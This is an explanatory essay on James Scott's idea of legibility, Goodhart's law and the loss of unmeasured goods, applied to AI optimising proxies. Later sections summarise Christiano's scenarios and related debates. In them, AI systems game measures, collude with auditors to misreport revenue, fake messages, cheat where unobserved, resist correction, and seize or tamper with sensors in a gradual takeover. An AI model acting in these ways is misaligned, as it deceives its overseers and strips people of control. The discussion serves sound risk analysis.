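# Legibility, measurement and the loss of unmeasured values in AI-run systems

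## Legibility, high modernism and the worry about AI

Legibility is the degree to which an administrator can use standard categories to record, compare and manage people and things from a distance. James C. Scott (1936–2024), who taught political science and anthropology at Yale, developed the idea in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that states simplify what they govern in order to tax, conscript and plan, and that they often damage what the simplification leaves out. Other writers have since applied the argument to artificial intelligence, worrying that powerful AI systems will improve whatever people measure while things they value but do not measure get worse unnoticed.

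Doctors' appointments in England show the pattern on a small scale. From 2000 the government had a target that patients should be able to see a general practitioner (GP), or family doctor, within 48 hours. According to Hansard (2003), the record of British parliamentary debates, practices could offer 51% of patients an appointment within two working days in 1997 and 86% in February 2003. By 2005 the recorded figure was 99.9%, according to the Health Foundation's *GP waiting times* (2019). Many practices met the target by refusing to book ahead. The Healthcare Commission, then the health service's inspectorate, surveyed 117,000 patients and found that 30% could not book more than two days in advance, according to Public Finance's *Too few GPs real cause of appointment chaos* (2005). A patient who wanted an appointment the following week had to ring again nearer the day and so, as Seamus Ward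 pointed out in *The patient will see you now*, could not plan time off work.

### Scott's concepts

Scott calls the records that officials work from "state simplifications" and compares them to abridged maps. To make them, officials fix a common unit or category, sort each case into it and count, and then add up the counts to get facts that nobody had before, such as the distribution of tuberculosis patients by income. In one of his examples, a person's working life may change from day to day, but in the statistics she is counted as either "gainfully employed" or not. The resulting facts cover only what interests officials, and they are written down, usually static, mostly about groups, and expressed on a standard scale.

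Simplification is not a fault in itself. A city map that included every pothole would be useless, and Scott says it makes no sense to fault a map for missing detail unless its purpose requires that detail. He also credits simplification with making public health measures and poor relief possible. Problems start when people with power remake the world to fit the map. A land register drawn up for taxation gives each plot a taxable owner, and because the register has legal force, it displaces older and messier arrangements for sharing land. German foresters even replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species that they could count easily.

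High modernism is Scott's name for great confidence that experts can redesign nature and society along scientific lines. It grew out of the industrial progress of roughly 1830 to 1914, and its adherents included the architect Le Corbusier, Lenin, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara and Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania. Scott regards it as a faith, distinct from science, whose adherents borrowed the authority of science without its scepticism and tended to mistake looking orderly for working well.

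Scott argues that the high modernists undervalued mētis, his Greek term for practical local knowledge that is gained by experience and hard to write down as rules. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from written instructions. The captain of a large ship hands over to a local pilot at the harbour mouth because general navigation is no substitute for knowing that port's sandbars and currents. In Scott's view, formal plans depend on such knowledge but cannot supply it. Workers can nearly halt a factory, for example, by following the rule book to the letter.

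Mētis is a kind of knowledge, distinct from the things people value. People easily confuse the two because a scheme that ignores one often ignores the other. But a planner might lose the pilot's knowledge and still bring the ship into port by other means. A planner might also keep every skilled worker and still destroy something the workers cared about.

### The four conditions for a disaster

Simplification alone does not produce catastrophe. Scott names four conditions and says that a full-scale disaster needs all of them:

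- officials who have simplified nature and society into administrative categories;
- a high-modernist belief that they can redesign what they have simplified;
- an authoritarian state that is willing and able to impose the design by force;
- a society too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

He has in mind events such as Soviet collectivisation and the forced movement of Tanzanian peasants into planned villages. He thinks the same utopian ambitions could lead to useful reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens.

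The English appointments target met the condition about categories and perhaps, weakly, the one about belief. It met neither of the others, and the outcome was correspondingly mild. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter complained to the prime minister, Tony Blair, on live television, and within months the government was preparing to guarantee advance booking. Scott's theory of disasters therefore applies only partly to the worry about AI, which mostly concerns slow losses in societies that still have elections and newspapers. The last condition still matters, because a bad measure does limited harm while the people it hurts can make someone change it.

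Scott's argument also applies to companies, which build and run most AI systems. He thought large companies and markets were just as strong a force for uniformity as governments, with the difference that "for capitalists, simplification must pay."

### Proxies, optimisation and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a simpler quantity that someone measures and pursues in place of what people care about. The share of patients who could see a GP within 48 hours was a proxy for easy access to a doctor. It was probably a fair one at first, because a practice with enough doctors would tend to offer both quick appointments and convenient ones.

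Optimisation means repeated change in whatever direction raises a chosen score, and it can happen without a master planner. Public Finance reported that GPs' pay and the official ratings of local health trusts both depended on the 48-hour figure. Thousands of practices therefore each had a reason to look for changes that raised it, and one easy change was to stop taking advance bookings. Training an AI model is optimisation in a more literal sense, because a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model in directions that should improve a score.

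Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in British monetary policy tended to break down when policymakers relied on them for control. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* attributes the better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She was writing about the auditing of British universities, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

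Goodhart's law covers only part of the worry about AI, though people often cite it as if it covered everything. The law concerns how much people can learn from a number. If a practice had invented its waiting times, the figure would have become worthless, but its patients would have been no worse off than before. If instead every practice had reported accurately and every patient who wanted a doctor within 48 hours had got one, the figure would have been true, but a parent trying to book an appointment for the following Thursday would still have failed. The worry about AI is mainly about this second kind of loss, which can happen even when the number is accurate.

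### Why a good goes unmeasured

An unmeasured good is something people value that a given set of measures does not record. The benefit of improving the measures depends on why they omit the good.

Sometimes a value goes unmeasured because nobody has bothered to measure it. Counting the patients who can book a week ahead is no harder than counting those who can get an appointment within two days, and Scotland had a target for each. But the Health Foundation doubts that two targets would come close to covering what patients want. Patients also care about which doctor they see, where, and whether in person, and they differ widely in what they would give up to be seen sooner. Adding measures one at a time works, but somebody has to think of each one first.

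Other goods take a lot of time or money to measure. Scott tells of a doctor who believed, after seeing thousands of infants in a busy clinic, that he could tell at a glance which ones were seriously ill. Tests could check such judgements, but they are slower and more expensive. Scott also repeats a story from medical training about a physician who was unusually good at spotting early syphilis but could not say how. Two colleagues watched him examine patients for weeks before they worked out that he was responding to a slight tremor of the eyes, which any doctor could then look for. If an AI system could do this kind of observation quickly and cheaply, fewer goods would be so hard to measure. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) takes roughly this view, proposing that language models could make context legible on a large scale. For example, a music streaming service records what someone plays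 but not whether she is working or has friends round.

The hardest case is a good that changes when it is measured. Friendship may be one, since two friends who kept a running score of favours would change the relationship they set out to measure. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) makes a related argument about public bodies that consult communities on their use of AI. It distinguishes testimony, which fits the institution's categories, from witnessing, which describes harm that those categories cannot express. It argues that more refined measurement makes matters worse, because it filters out witnessing more efficiently. The argument is theoretical, and a sceptic could reply that an agency that ignores a complaint may have understood it. Still, it conflicts directly with the hope that better tools will make meaning legible. Better instruments are the remedy if the missing good is merely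 hard to record, but if recording changes it, the remedy is to keep some decisions from depending on the score at all.

The boundary between these cases moves. The eye tremor looked like pure intuition until someone named it.

### Four claims inside the worry about AI

The worry, familiar from a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, combines four claims:

1. The manager, whether a person or an AI system, sees only simplified categories.
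2. An optimiser pushes on those categories.
3. Goods outside the categories decline.
4. The decline does not show in the record until late.

Any of these claims could be false even if the ones before it were true. The claim about simplified categories is less obvious for AI than it was for an eighteenth-century tax office, because AI systems can use far more data and can read ordinary prose. Will Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, doubts that data alone solve the problem. He cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey on the categories Facebook assigned its users for advertisers. Although Facebook is known for having extensive data on its users, some 27% felt that their categories misrepresented them, and another 11% had no category. But 59% found their categories at least somewhat accurate, the system predates today's language models, and being put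 in the wrong advertising group does most people very little harm.

Pressure to improve a measure makes other things worse only when the measured and unmeasured goods compete for the same time, money or attention. In 2005 the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, blamed the booking problems under the appointments target on a shortage of GPs. On this account, practices had too few doctors to offer both fast appointments and advance ones, so holding slots open for the next day left fewer to book for the following week. This is partly a defence of the target, but it also shows when such a target does damage.

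The target had been in place for about five years when Blair faced the complaint on television. Jeremy Laurance, in *Why does it have to be so hard to see a doctor?*, describes him as baffled by the idea that GPs were insisting people come in sooner than they wanted. His officials would have briefed him on the official figures, which did not cover advance booking.

All of this can happen without anyone lying. The English data were unreliable, which the Health Foundation attributes to flaws in how they were collected. Only 74% of patients reported having seen a GP within 48 hours, against the 99.9% on record. But perfect data would not have fixed the booking problem. Similarly, an AI system can cause this kind of problem while doing what its operators asked and reporting every number truthfully. Checks for deception, however good, would not detect the problem.

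The evidence on these claims comes in four very different kinds. Historical cases cover enough time to reveal a delayed decline, which few other sources do, but Scott looked for schemes that had failed, so we cannot use his cases to estimate how often simplification does harm. Field studies in clinics, schools and factories are a better test of whether unmeasured goods decline, because researchers can compare the measured and unmeasured parts of the same job before and after a target is introduced. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out when, under given assumptions, pressure on one quantity must lower another. Conceptual analysis bears on the claim about categories, particularly whether any category could capture a given good.

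Scenario arguments offer reasons to expect an AI system to try harder than a human manager to raise a measure. Experiments with AI models can test this if researchers hold back a second, better measure that the model is not trying to raise. Observations of AI in everyday use indicate whether the laboratory results carry over. Surveys and official statistics provide evidence about what the record omits now and how long a loss can go unrecorded.

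The claim about delay is the hardest to test. The evidence includes the 30% of patients who could not book ahead only because the Healthcare Commission asked them, separately from the figures that practices supplied. A loss that nobody has asked about appears in no study, so the documented cases lean towards goods that somebody eventually managed to measure.

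## Historical case studies: forests, villages and registers

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott's longest record of a delayed loss comes from German state forestry, which he treats as a model for the rest of the book. Another of his main examples, the resettlement of rural Tanzania in the 1970s, went wrong much faster.

### German scientific forestry

Officials in Prussia and Saxony developed scientific forestry between about 1765 and 1800, when their princes wanted a predictable income from the woods. Scott retold this history in 2010 for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, an online debate about his book hosted by the libertarian Cato Institute. Foresters marked out sample plots, sorted the trees into five size classes and counted them. They estimated the timber in each class with the formula for the volume of a cone. They then used these figures and assumptions about growth to calculate how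 much they could cut each year without running down the stock. The treasury saw the whole forest as one number, the revenue it could yield in a year.

That number left out most of what villagers took from the woods, including leaves for fodder and thatch, nuts, kindling, fence posts, and bark for medicines and tanning. It also left out nearly every plant and animal except the trees worth selling and the large game that nobles hunted.

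Foresters then changed the forest to suit the method. They cleared the underbrush and planted Norway spruce or Scots pine, all of one age, in straight rows. Crews could tend such a forest by following a few simple rules, and merchants could buy logs of uniform size. According to Scott, the new forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century, and foresters around the world copied them.

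Production fell in the later crops. Spruce takes about 80 years to mature, so trees planted in 1800 would have been ready to fell around 1880, and nobody could have judged the second crop until about 1900 or later. Scott argues that the first crop lived off rich soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Once foresters had removed the underbrush and dead wood, and many birds and insects had gone with them, little replaced what the trees took from the soil. Scott quotes the German forester Richard Plochmann, who estimated that production fell by 20 to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce.

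The early figures accurately recorded how much timber came out of the forest, but not the condition of the soil that produced it.

### How well the forestry story holds up

Later measurements support a milder version of Scott's account. The British forester Julian Evans reviewed the evidence on replanted forests for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*. He identifies the main German source as a 1923 study of spruce in Saxony by a forester named Wiedemann. Wiedemann found that growth had dropped by two quality classes in the second and third crops, but only in 8% of plantations. Evans attributes most of the decline to planting spruce on unsuitable land. By the 1990s young spruce in Saxony and Thuringia was growing faster than similar stands had 50 or 100 years earlier.

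Evans also collected results from other countries, where replanting turned out well or badly depending largely on how foresters treated the ground.

| Plantation | Growth after replanting | Main reasons Evans gives |
|---|---|---|
| Pine, South Australia | Second crop about 30% lower in the 1960s; later crops better than the first | Clearing methods that removed organic matter, and weeds; foresters then corrected both and planted better stock |
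| Pine, Swaziland | Third crop 11% larger than the second on most soils | Crews left branches and debris on the ground |
| Chinese fir, southern China | Second crop about 10% lower, third up to a further 40% lower | Crews stripped or burned the organic matter |

The South Australian case is hard to reconcile with the idea that growing one species in rows must ruin the land, although a defender of Scott could reply that better-bred trees and extra carbon dioxide and nitrogen from the air may be hiding damage to the soil. Evans raises this possibility himself.

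Scott's essay also links the plantations to the word *Waldsterben*, or "forest death". Germans adopted the word in the early 1980s for damage they blamed mainly on air pollution, so it is weak evidence about single-species planting. Evans reports in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry* that researchers blamed even the older decline in Saxony on insects and polluted air as well as monoculture.

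Historians have also questioned the popular version of the story, told for example by Alexander (2017) in *Book Review*, in which Enlightenment rationalists decided to clear all the forests and plant spruce instead. Around Saxony's mines, mining and smelting had already consumed the old forest by about 1700, according to the information site Forstwirtschaft in Deutschland. Villagers had worn down other woods by grazing animals and raking up fallen leaves, so some of the customary uses that foresters suppressed were bad for the trees. Raking removes nutrients, and Evans lists its end among the reasons European forests now grow faster.

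Historians disagree about whether the princes faced a shortage of wood. Joachim Radkau argues that they did not. According to a book review quoted on the blog Environment, Law, and History (2013), he holds that states largely invented the fear of deforestation because they wanted to control the supply of wood and raise its price, and that custom and local wood courts had regulated the older forest. Schenk (2006), in *Wood shortage in the 18th century*, reports that other forest historians answered in the 1990s that the historical complaints reflected real shortages. Kuester (2013), in *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany*, describes the argument as unresolved.

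If Radkau is right, the foresters took the woods from people who were managing them adequately; if not, they were dealing with a real problem and had some success. *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, by Hölzl and Oosthoek, reports that forest cover in the German states stopped shrinking and began to recover relatively early, and that in many countries this shift coincided with the arrival of state forestry. It also cautions that foresters wrote much of the older history themselves and liked to present their profession as the necessary answer to over-exploitation.

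Scott's version also overstates how united and powerful the foresters were. The historian Bernd-Stefan Grewe (2011) describes considerable resistance from farming people, and says that foresters often could enforce the new system only after industrialisation had begun. Some members of the profession objected too. Mölder (2017) recounts that in 1815 August Niemann, a forestry writer in Schleswig-Holstein, opposed turning broadleaf woods into conifer plantations because it would change the whole character of a region. Even a carefully compiled yield table would not have recorded that loss.

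This distinction matters more for the worry about AI than the dispute over spruce yields does. The decline in timber growth was slow, but it eventually appeared in the foresters' own figures, and they could do something about it. Villagers lost grazing and firewood straight away and knew it, but the figures never recorded their loss. Evans's reassuring results don't cover it either, because he deliberately considers only what he calls "narrow-sense" sustainability, meaning whether the land can keep growing trees, and leaves aside the wider environmental and social questions.

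### Villagisation in Tanzania

Julius Nyerere, who led Tanzania from independence in 1961, wanted farmers to live in villages. Most lived in scattered homesteads, and he argued that the government could not provide schools, clinics, clean water or tractors to people spread so thinly. Moving was voluntary at first. By 1973 about two million people, some 15% of the population, lived in the new villages. Late that year Nyerere ordered the rest of the rural population to move into villages by the end of 1976.

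Scott estimates that officials moved at least five million people in three years. Militia loaded families onto lorries and in some places burned their houses so they could not return. Planners put the villages along roads, often choosing sites from a map, and laid out the houses in rows. Regional officials competed to report how many people they had moved. By 1977 the official count of villagers was about 13 million. This included many people who had never moved, because officials had registered their existing settlements as villages.

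The new layout made the countryside much easier to administer. An official could drive to most settlements, count the households and check whether each had planted the acreage the government required. Before the move, a family might have worked several small plots on different soils, so that a bad year on one did not ruin them, and let exhausted plots recover. That arrangement was very hard to inspect, and it depended on knowledge of the particular land that was of little use 20 miles away.

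According to Scott, about 60% of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, and farmers had to walk long distances to reach usable plots. Tanzania imported large amounts of food between 1973 and 1975. Nyerere said the 1.2 billion shillings spent on these imports would have bought a cow for every family in the country.

It is hard to say how much of the shortage the resettlement caused, because there was also a drought in 1973 and 1974, world oil and grain prices rose sharply, and the state had been paying farmers little for their crops. State purchases of maize recovered later in the decade, after better rains and higher official prices, so at least some of the damage to farming was temporary. Primary schooling, one of the things Nyerere had promised, also expanded quickly.

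In a 2001 review of Scott's book, the political theorist Russell Hardin argued that collectivised farming failed because of bad incentives, not because planners neglected local knowledge. Farmers who gain little from working on a communal field will neglect it even if the planner has chosen the right crop. Bad incentives are a good explanation of the poor work on Tanzania's communal fields, but they do not explain why so many villages were on dry land.

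The treatment of the Ruvuma Development Association is harder to attribute to drought or prices. The association was a federation of more than a dozen self-governing villages in southern Tanzania whose members had chosen to set up communal farms. They were doing roughly what Nyerere said he wanted, but they answered to one another rather than to party officials. The ruling party shut the association down in 1969.

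The harm appeared sooner in Tanzania than in the German forests, as farmers could see within a season or two that the harvest was poor. The government could carry on because Tanzania had one legal party and the government controlled the press, so farmers had few ways to object besides working slowly or slipping away. Scott lists this weakness of society among his four conditions.

### Registers that change what they record

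A register can change behaviour with far less physical effort than the forest and the villages required. France began taxing doors and windows under the Directory, the government of 1795 to 1799, because an assessor could count them from the street and infer the size of a house. Scott's Cato essay says that peasants then built or altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. When revenue fell, the state could make up the loss by raising the charge per opening, which gave people a reason to brick up more windows. Scott says the effect on rural health lasted for more than a century, which is plausible, though he gives no health figures.

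Categories can also create the groups they are meant to describe. When the Dutch arrived in Batavia, now Jakarta, they identified some of the inhabitants as "Chinese", although these people did not describe themselves that way and their customs blended into those around them. Colonial officials gave this group its own zone, courts, schools and headmen. After about 60 years, Scott writes, people had come to live the identity that the Dutch had largely made up, so anyone who checked the register then would have found it accurate.

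### Where legibility helped

Scott accepts that standard categories can save lives. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the "Guilford Road", while people in Guilford call it the "Durham Road". Several other towns also have a Durham Road. These names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher sending help to someone bleeding after a car crash needs an unambiguous name, such as "Route 77".

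Disease mapping is a stronger case, because legibility revealed something nobody knew locally. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow compared households supplied by two water companies. The General Register Office, which had recorded deaths in England since 1837, gave him the addresses of the dead. In the first seven weeks there were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall company, which took its water from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage. The figure for the Lambeth company, which drew its water further upstream, was 37. A doctor who knew every family in a street could not have seen this difference. Snow still had to go door to door to find out which company served each house.

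The campaign against smallpox also combined central records with local knowledge. After 1967 the World Health Organization and national health services relied less on mass vaccination and concentrated on finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. The share of a population vaccinated was easy to report, but it could be high while the disease kept spreading among people the vaccinators had missed. Searchers therefore carried pictures of the rash from village to village and asked people whether they had seen it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. In South Asia vaccinators sometimes used force, so the campaign's success does not support a simple contrast between helpful voluntary schemes and harmful compulsory ones.

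People can also use registers to make claims against the authorities. In *The Right of Registration*, the historian Simon Szreter (2007) argued that the English parish registers begun in 1538 helped ordinary people prove inheritances and claim poor relief. People the state has never recorded are safer from conscription, but they have more trouble proving that the state owes them anything.

Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2017), in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity*, tested the benefits of legibility across countries, measuring it by a common error in censuses. People who do not know their exact age tend to give one that ends in 0 or 5, so a census with little bunching at these ages suggests a government that knows its population well. By this measure, more legible countries collected more tax and provided more public goods. Lee and Zhang argue that this is because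 a government needs information about individuals to stop them from using public services without contributing. The direction of cause is uncertain, however. Economic historians use the same bunching to measure basic numeracy, and a country with good schools may have both citizens who know their ages and an effective government. The study also does not show whether things it did not measure got worse.

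### DeLong and the Cato Unbound debate

The best-known argument about Scott's book concerns markets. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), the Berkeley economist J. Bradford DeLong praised the book and read it as the final stage of the Austrian economists' long case against central planning. Friedrich Hayek, the most famous of them, had argued that prices make use of scattered knowledge that no planner could gather. DeLong thought that Scott was repeating Hayek while refusing to admit it, and that this led Scott to wrongly blame markets for similar harm.

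In *DeLong, Scott and Hayek*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2007) summarised the charge against Scott and defended him, arguing that he had real and partly convincing reasons for disagreeing with Hayek. Farrell pointed out that global markets work by sorting goods into standard grades, and that this sorting loses what growers know about a particular crop. Timothy B. Lee, a contributor to Cato Unbound, replied that every large cooperative effort discards some information, but that markets have the advantage of letting rival standards compete. If tomatoes that taste of rubber do well under the usual grades, for example, another firm can set a stricter standard and sell better ones.

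Lee's reply works for tomatoes because customers can taste the difference soon after they buy them. It would have been little help to the owner of a spruce forest, who would have died before the second crop showed any weakness. Competition corrects a bad measure when customers notice what is missing and can buy elsewhere. These two conditions are also worth checking when companies use a score to sell AI systems.

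In his own 2010 contribution, DeLong asked whether being hard for the state to see protects people. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away his soldiers and using them as private enforcers. One of those landlords, Flavius Apion, had a tenant called Anoup, who wrote to beg for mercy over a debt and called himself a slave, though legally he was free. The emperor could not see what happened on the estate, but that did not make Anoup free in practice. DeLong answered "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the idea that local arrangements protect people from the state. Donald Boudreaux, an economist at George Mason University, asked his fellow libertarians why, if ignorant states leave people free, freedom and prosperity did not flourish before the modern state.

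### The objection that Scott chose failures

The cases in Scott's book match its subtitle, *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*. Scott could choose from all countries and all of history, so he was bound to find examples. In a 1999 review, the Stanford political scientist David Laitin complained that the evidence was "selective and eclectic" and that Scott made little attempt to weigh cases that went against his argument.

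Scott's main defence is that he claimed less than this suggests. He wrote in the book that he opposed only planning that shuts out local knowledge, not planning in general, and his four conditions exclude most government schemes. In the Cato debate he accepted that standardisation might bring gains in wealth and emancipation, perhaps "massive" ones. The French Revolution's standard citizen, with equal rights, was a great advance on the medieval estates, though it also made Napoleon's mass conscription possible. Scott now said that the most important question was how far people had been forced to accept the standard. Language, for example, is highly standardised, but speakers change it all the time and no academy can stop them.

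These replies make the theory more reasonable, but they don't fix the sample. To learn how often simplification does harm, someone would have to list schemes before knowing how they turned out, and then follow them all, including the unremarkable ones that worked. Scott's cases are good evidence of how the harm happens. A reader can follow the damage from a count of timber to a change in planting to poorer soil, and see that it can go unnoticed for as little as a harvest or as long as a century.

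Forestry is the only case here with anything like a rate, because Wiedemann's 8% is a share of plantations in general, not only of failed ones. The figure covers only one region and one kind of loss, though. Evans warns that foresters mostly compared successive crops where they already suspected a problem, and that owners rarely kept records from one crop to the next. He takes the lack of records for most of the world's plantations as a sign that nobody there saw much to worry about. He may well be right, but the records would also be missing if nobody had measured a slow decline.

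## Arguments that AI would pursue what can be measured

In the LessWrong post *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019), then a researcher at OpenAI, gives a reason to expect AI systems to favour measurable things: developers build these systems by trial and error, which requires a score. The first part of the post makes this argument and describes slow damage that could occur without AI systems seeking power for themselves, while the second part concerns systems that do seek power and could cause a sudden breakdown.

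### Why trial and error favours measurable goals

In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a statistical model of Bob and search for the message most likely to move him. Both methods work because the result is easy to observe and arrives soon. If the same person instead wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, no quick result will show whether the advice was good, so they have to understand the question. Experience still helps, but only if they can work out what it implies.

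He lists five pairs of goals that can come apart in this way:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping her work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to her knowledge of the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction people report | Helping people live good lives |
| Cutting reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing wealth on paper | Increasing real control over resources |

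The measure is easier to correct in some of these pairs than in others. Many countries survey the public about crimes that victims never reported to the police, so a government that distrusts police figures can use the surveys as a better measure. Nobody has a comparable check on whether people who report high satisfaction are living good lives.

Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because a computer can test far more strategies than any human team. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, a post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he argued that organisations with easily measured goals already tend to beat the others, and that AI would increase their advantage. He was not predicting that competition itself would become fiercer.

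A wider gap does harm only where the two goals conflict, as they did over doctors' appointments in England. If AI made companies ten times better at raising profits and slightly better at making good products, their customers would still gain. But customers would lose if misleading them were the quickest way to raise profits. How often this is true will differ by industry, and researchers can find out by studying each one.

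In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) added a reason to expect more training on measured results as AI takes on complicated work. An engineer who understands an AI's factory design can judge it by the reasoning behind it. If she can't follow the design, she can only build the factory, see how it performs and reward the AI accordingly. Plant breeders have long worked this way, choosing the highest-yielding plants without knowing why they yield more.

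The researcher Tobias Baumann, commenting on the 2019 post, asked why AI should make any of this worse. He argued that people in organisations already chase whatever is easy to measure, and that a system with general intelligence ought to be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals as well. Christiano agreed that AI need not prefer easily measured goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with current methods, which amount to trying many things and doing more of what works. He added that getting past this problem would in some sense require solving alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want. Developers can test this part of the disagreement by trying to train models on hard-to-measure work and seeing how well they do.

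Zvi Mowshowitz, another commenter, drew the opposite conclusion from Baumann's observation. He thought the post described what was already happening, and that institutions had largely lost the ability to pursue anything that had no short-term measure.

The history of optimization offers some reassurance. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best value of one quantity within a set of limits. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to serve whatever menu the IBM 701 computer produced. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for an ordinary, sensible diet. People learned what the method was good for, and they continued to care about love and justice even though a computer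 could not calculate them.

But Dantzig read the menu before following it, and anyone could see, without training, that 500 gallons of vinegar was a mistake. The precedent is less reassuring for an AI system that acts without waiting for approval and makes mistakes that look reasonable.

Critics have also asked why measurability deserves more attention than the other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulties with cause and effect. One answer is that better methods should reduce those other weaknesses, but developers cannot reward a result they have no way of judging.

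### Why correction would become harder

Christiano expects people to notice early failures, improve their proxies and ban the worst abuses, which would work for a while. Police who used AI to reduce complaints might at first do so by preventing crime, and later by hiding their failures and discouraging people from complaining. A city could respond by switching to a different measure. But as the systems grew more complicated, people would need AI to find the faults and design the fixes, and developers would have trained that AI on some measure too. Eventually any large reform would have to overcome millions of systems that were each pursuing a simple goal.

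He doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Many people might sense a problem and vote for reform without knowing what to reform.

Christiano gave a fuller version in 2021 in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In it, an investor's AI adviser puts her money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can fake the messages from it. People respond by adding checks: they penalise the adviser when the fraud comes to light, use the corrected accounts and watch the city by satellite. Over time machines come to build the sensors, run the audits and judge the warnings, and people are "healthier and happier in every way they can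 measure". By then only a person with a new idea about what to look for could improve the checks, and people are too slow. In the end the machines seize or destroy the sensors.

Christiano did not present this as a forecast. He wrote that it assumed a harder alignment problem and a worse outcome than he expected, though also a more competent society.

The story depends on what an AI system learns when someone catches it cheating. Christiano said it may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat only where nobody will find out, and both would earn a good score from then on. He did not know which would happen, but said that if the problem was real, there would probably be clear experimental evidence in advance.

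Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) proposes five obstacles that could stop people from reversing course once they saw the harm. The first is competition. A police chief who gave up biased crime-prediction software and paid more staff to think about fairness would, on a fixed budget, probably report worse crime figures than her colleagues. The second is lobbying by those who profit, and the third is honest doubt about the harm, since most easily defined measures would be improving. The fourth is that people might come to depend on the AI systems and lose the skills to do without them, and the fifth is that the systems might resist.

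Clarke saw most of these obstacles in the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because other chiefs had them, and trade with the British made Māori better off at first. The British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, liked the comparison but questioned the police example. He said that if the software reduced crime and saved money, people might on reflection prefer it despite its bias. He also pointed out that researchers can look inside an AI system much more easily than inside a human brain. Another commenter replied that it is still easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, partly because one can ask the editor.

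Societies do sometimes overcome competition, lobbying and doubt. Motorists could easily tell that lead in petrol made engines run better, but for decades hardly anyone measured the harm it did to children's brains. Oil and chemical companies defended leaded petrol, but governments eventually banned it. The last country to do so acted in 2021, almost a century after the fuel's introduction in the 1920s, which shows that a loss can be very large even if it is reversible.

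A comment on the original post quotes Christiano's later view that the problem becomes permanent mainly through AI systems seeking power. The disastrous version of the first part of his post therefore depends on the second part. A slow decline that people could in principle reverse does not, and it is closer to what happened in the Saxon plantations.

### Would people use AI to repair the damage?

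Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, doubted that the condition Christiano describes could last long. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would at once use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media companies that maximise clicks. People who could no longer reverse such harms would soon lose almost all control. Shulman therefore expected one extreme or the other, though he could imagine AI systems taking over some countries while people still governed the rest.

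Christiano's closest answer came just earlier in the same exchange. His median expectation was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would probably still have prevented the most blatant failures, such as AI that kills people or tampers with sensors, for a long time. He was describing the failures he found most likely, which could be close calls. In the 2021 story, he conceded that he had left out the huge amount of alignment work that would be under way, much of it done by AI. He thought there was a reasonable chance that this work would fail.

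The commenter SoerenMind identified the main difficulty with Shulman's proposal, which is that a partly aligned system might pursue the wrong goal when asked to improve alignment. Its help is safe only if people can check its answers, and if they could check answers that well, they would have had little trouble supervising AI in the first place. So Shulman is right if checking a solution is much easier than finding one. That is often true in mathematics, where a proof can take years to find and an afternoon to verify. It is less obviously true of advice on running a school, because the results may take 20 years to appear and people will disagree about them.

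Researchers can test this by giving people an AI assistant and a task whose right answer only the researchers know, then counting the uncaught mistakes. This method works only for tasks that have a right answer, and Christiano worries least about those.

### Growth without influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. This loss could occur even if every AI system did what its operator asked.

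The argument begins with why institutions serve people. They do so partly because people push them to, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so a company that wants to make money usually has to hire people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and the profits it generates provide most of the tax revenue, companies and governments lose less by neglecting people.

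Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome "relative disempowerment". Workers' share of national income falls towards zero, but people stay comfortable because they own shares or receive payments from the state. Technology advances quickly and GDP grows, but more and more of that growth comes from AI-run firms supplying one another, for example by building huge computing centres for calculations that no person understands or needs. Someone on a generous state income might eat better than their parents did but have no say in whether the land near their home is used for houses or data centres.

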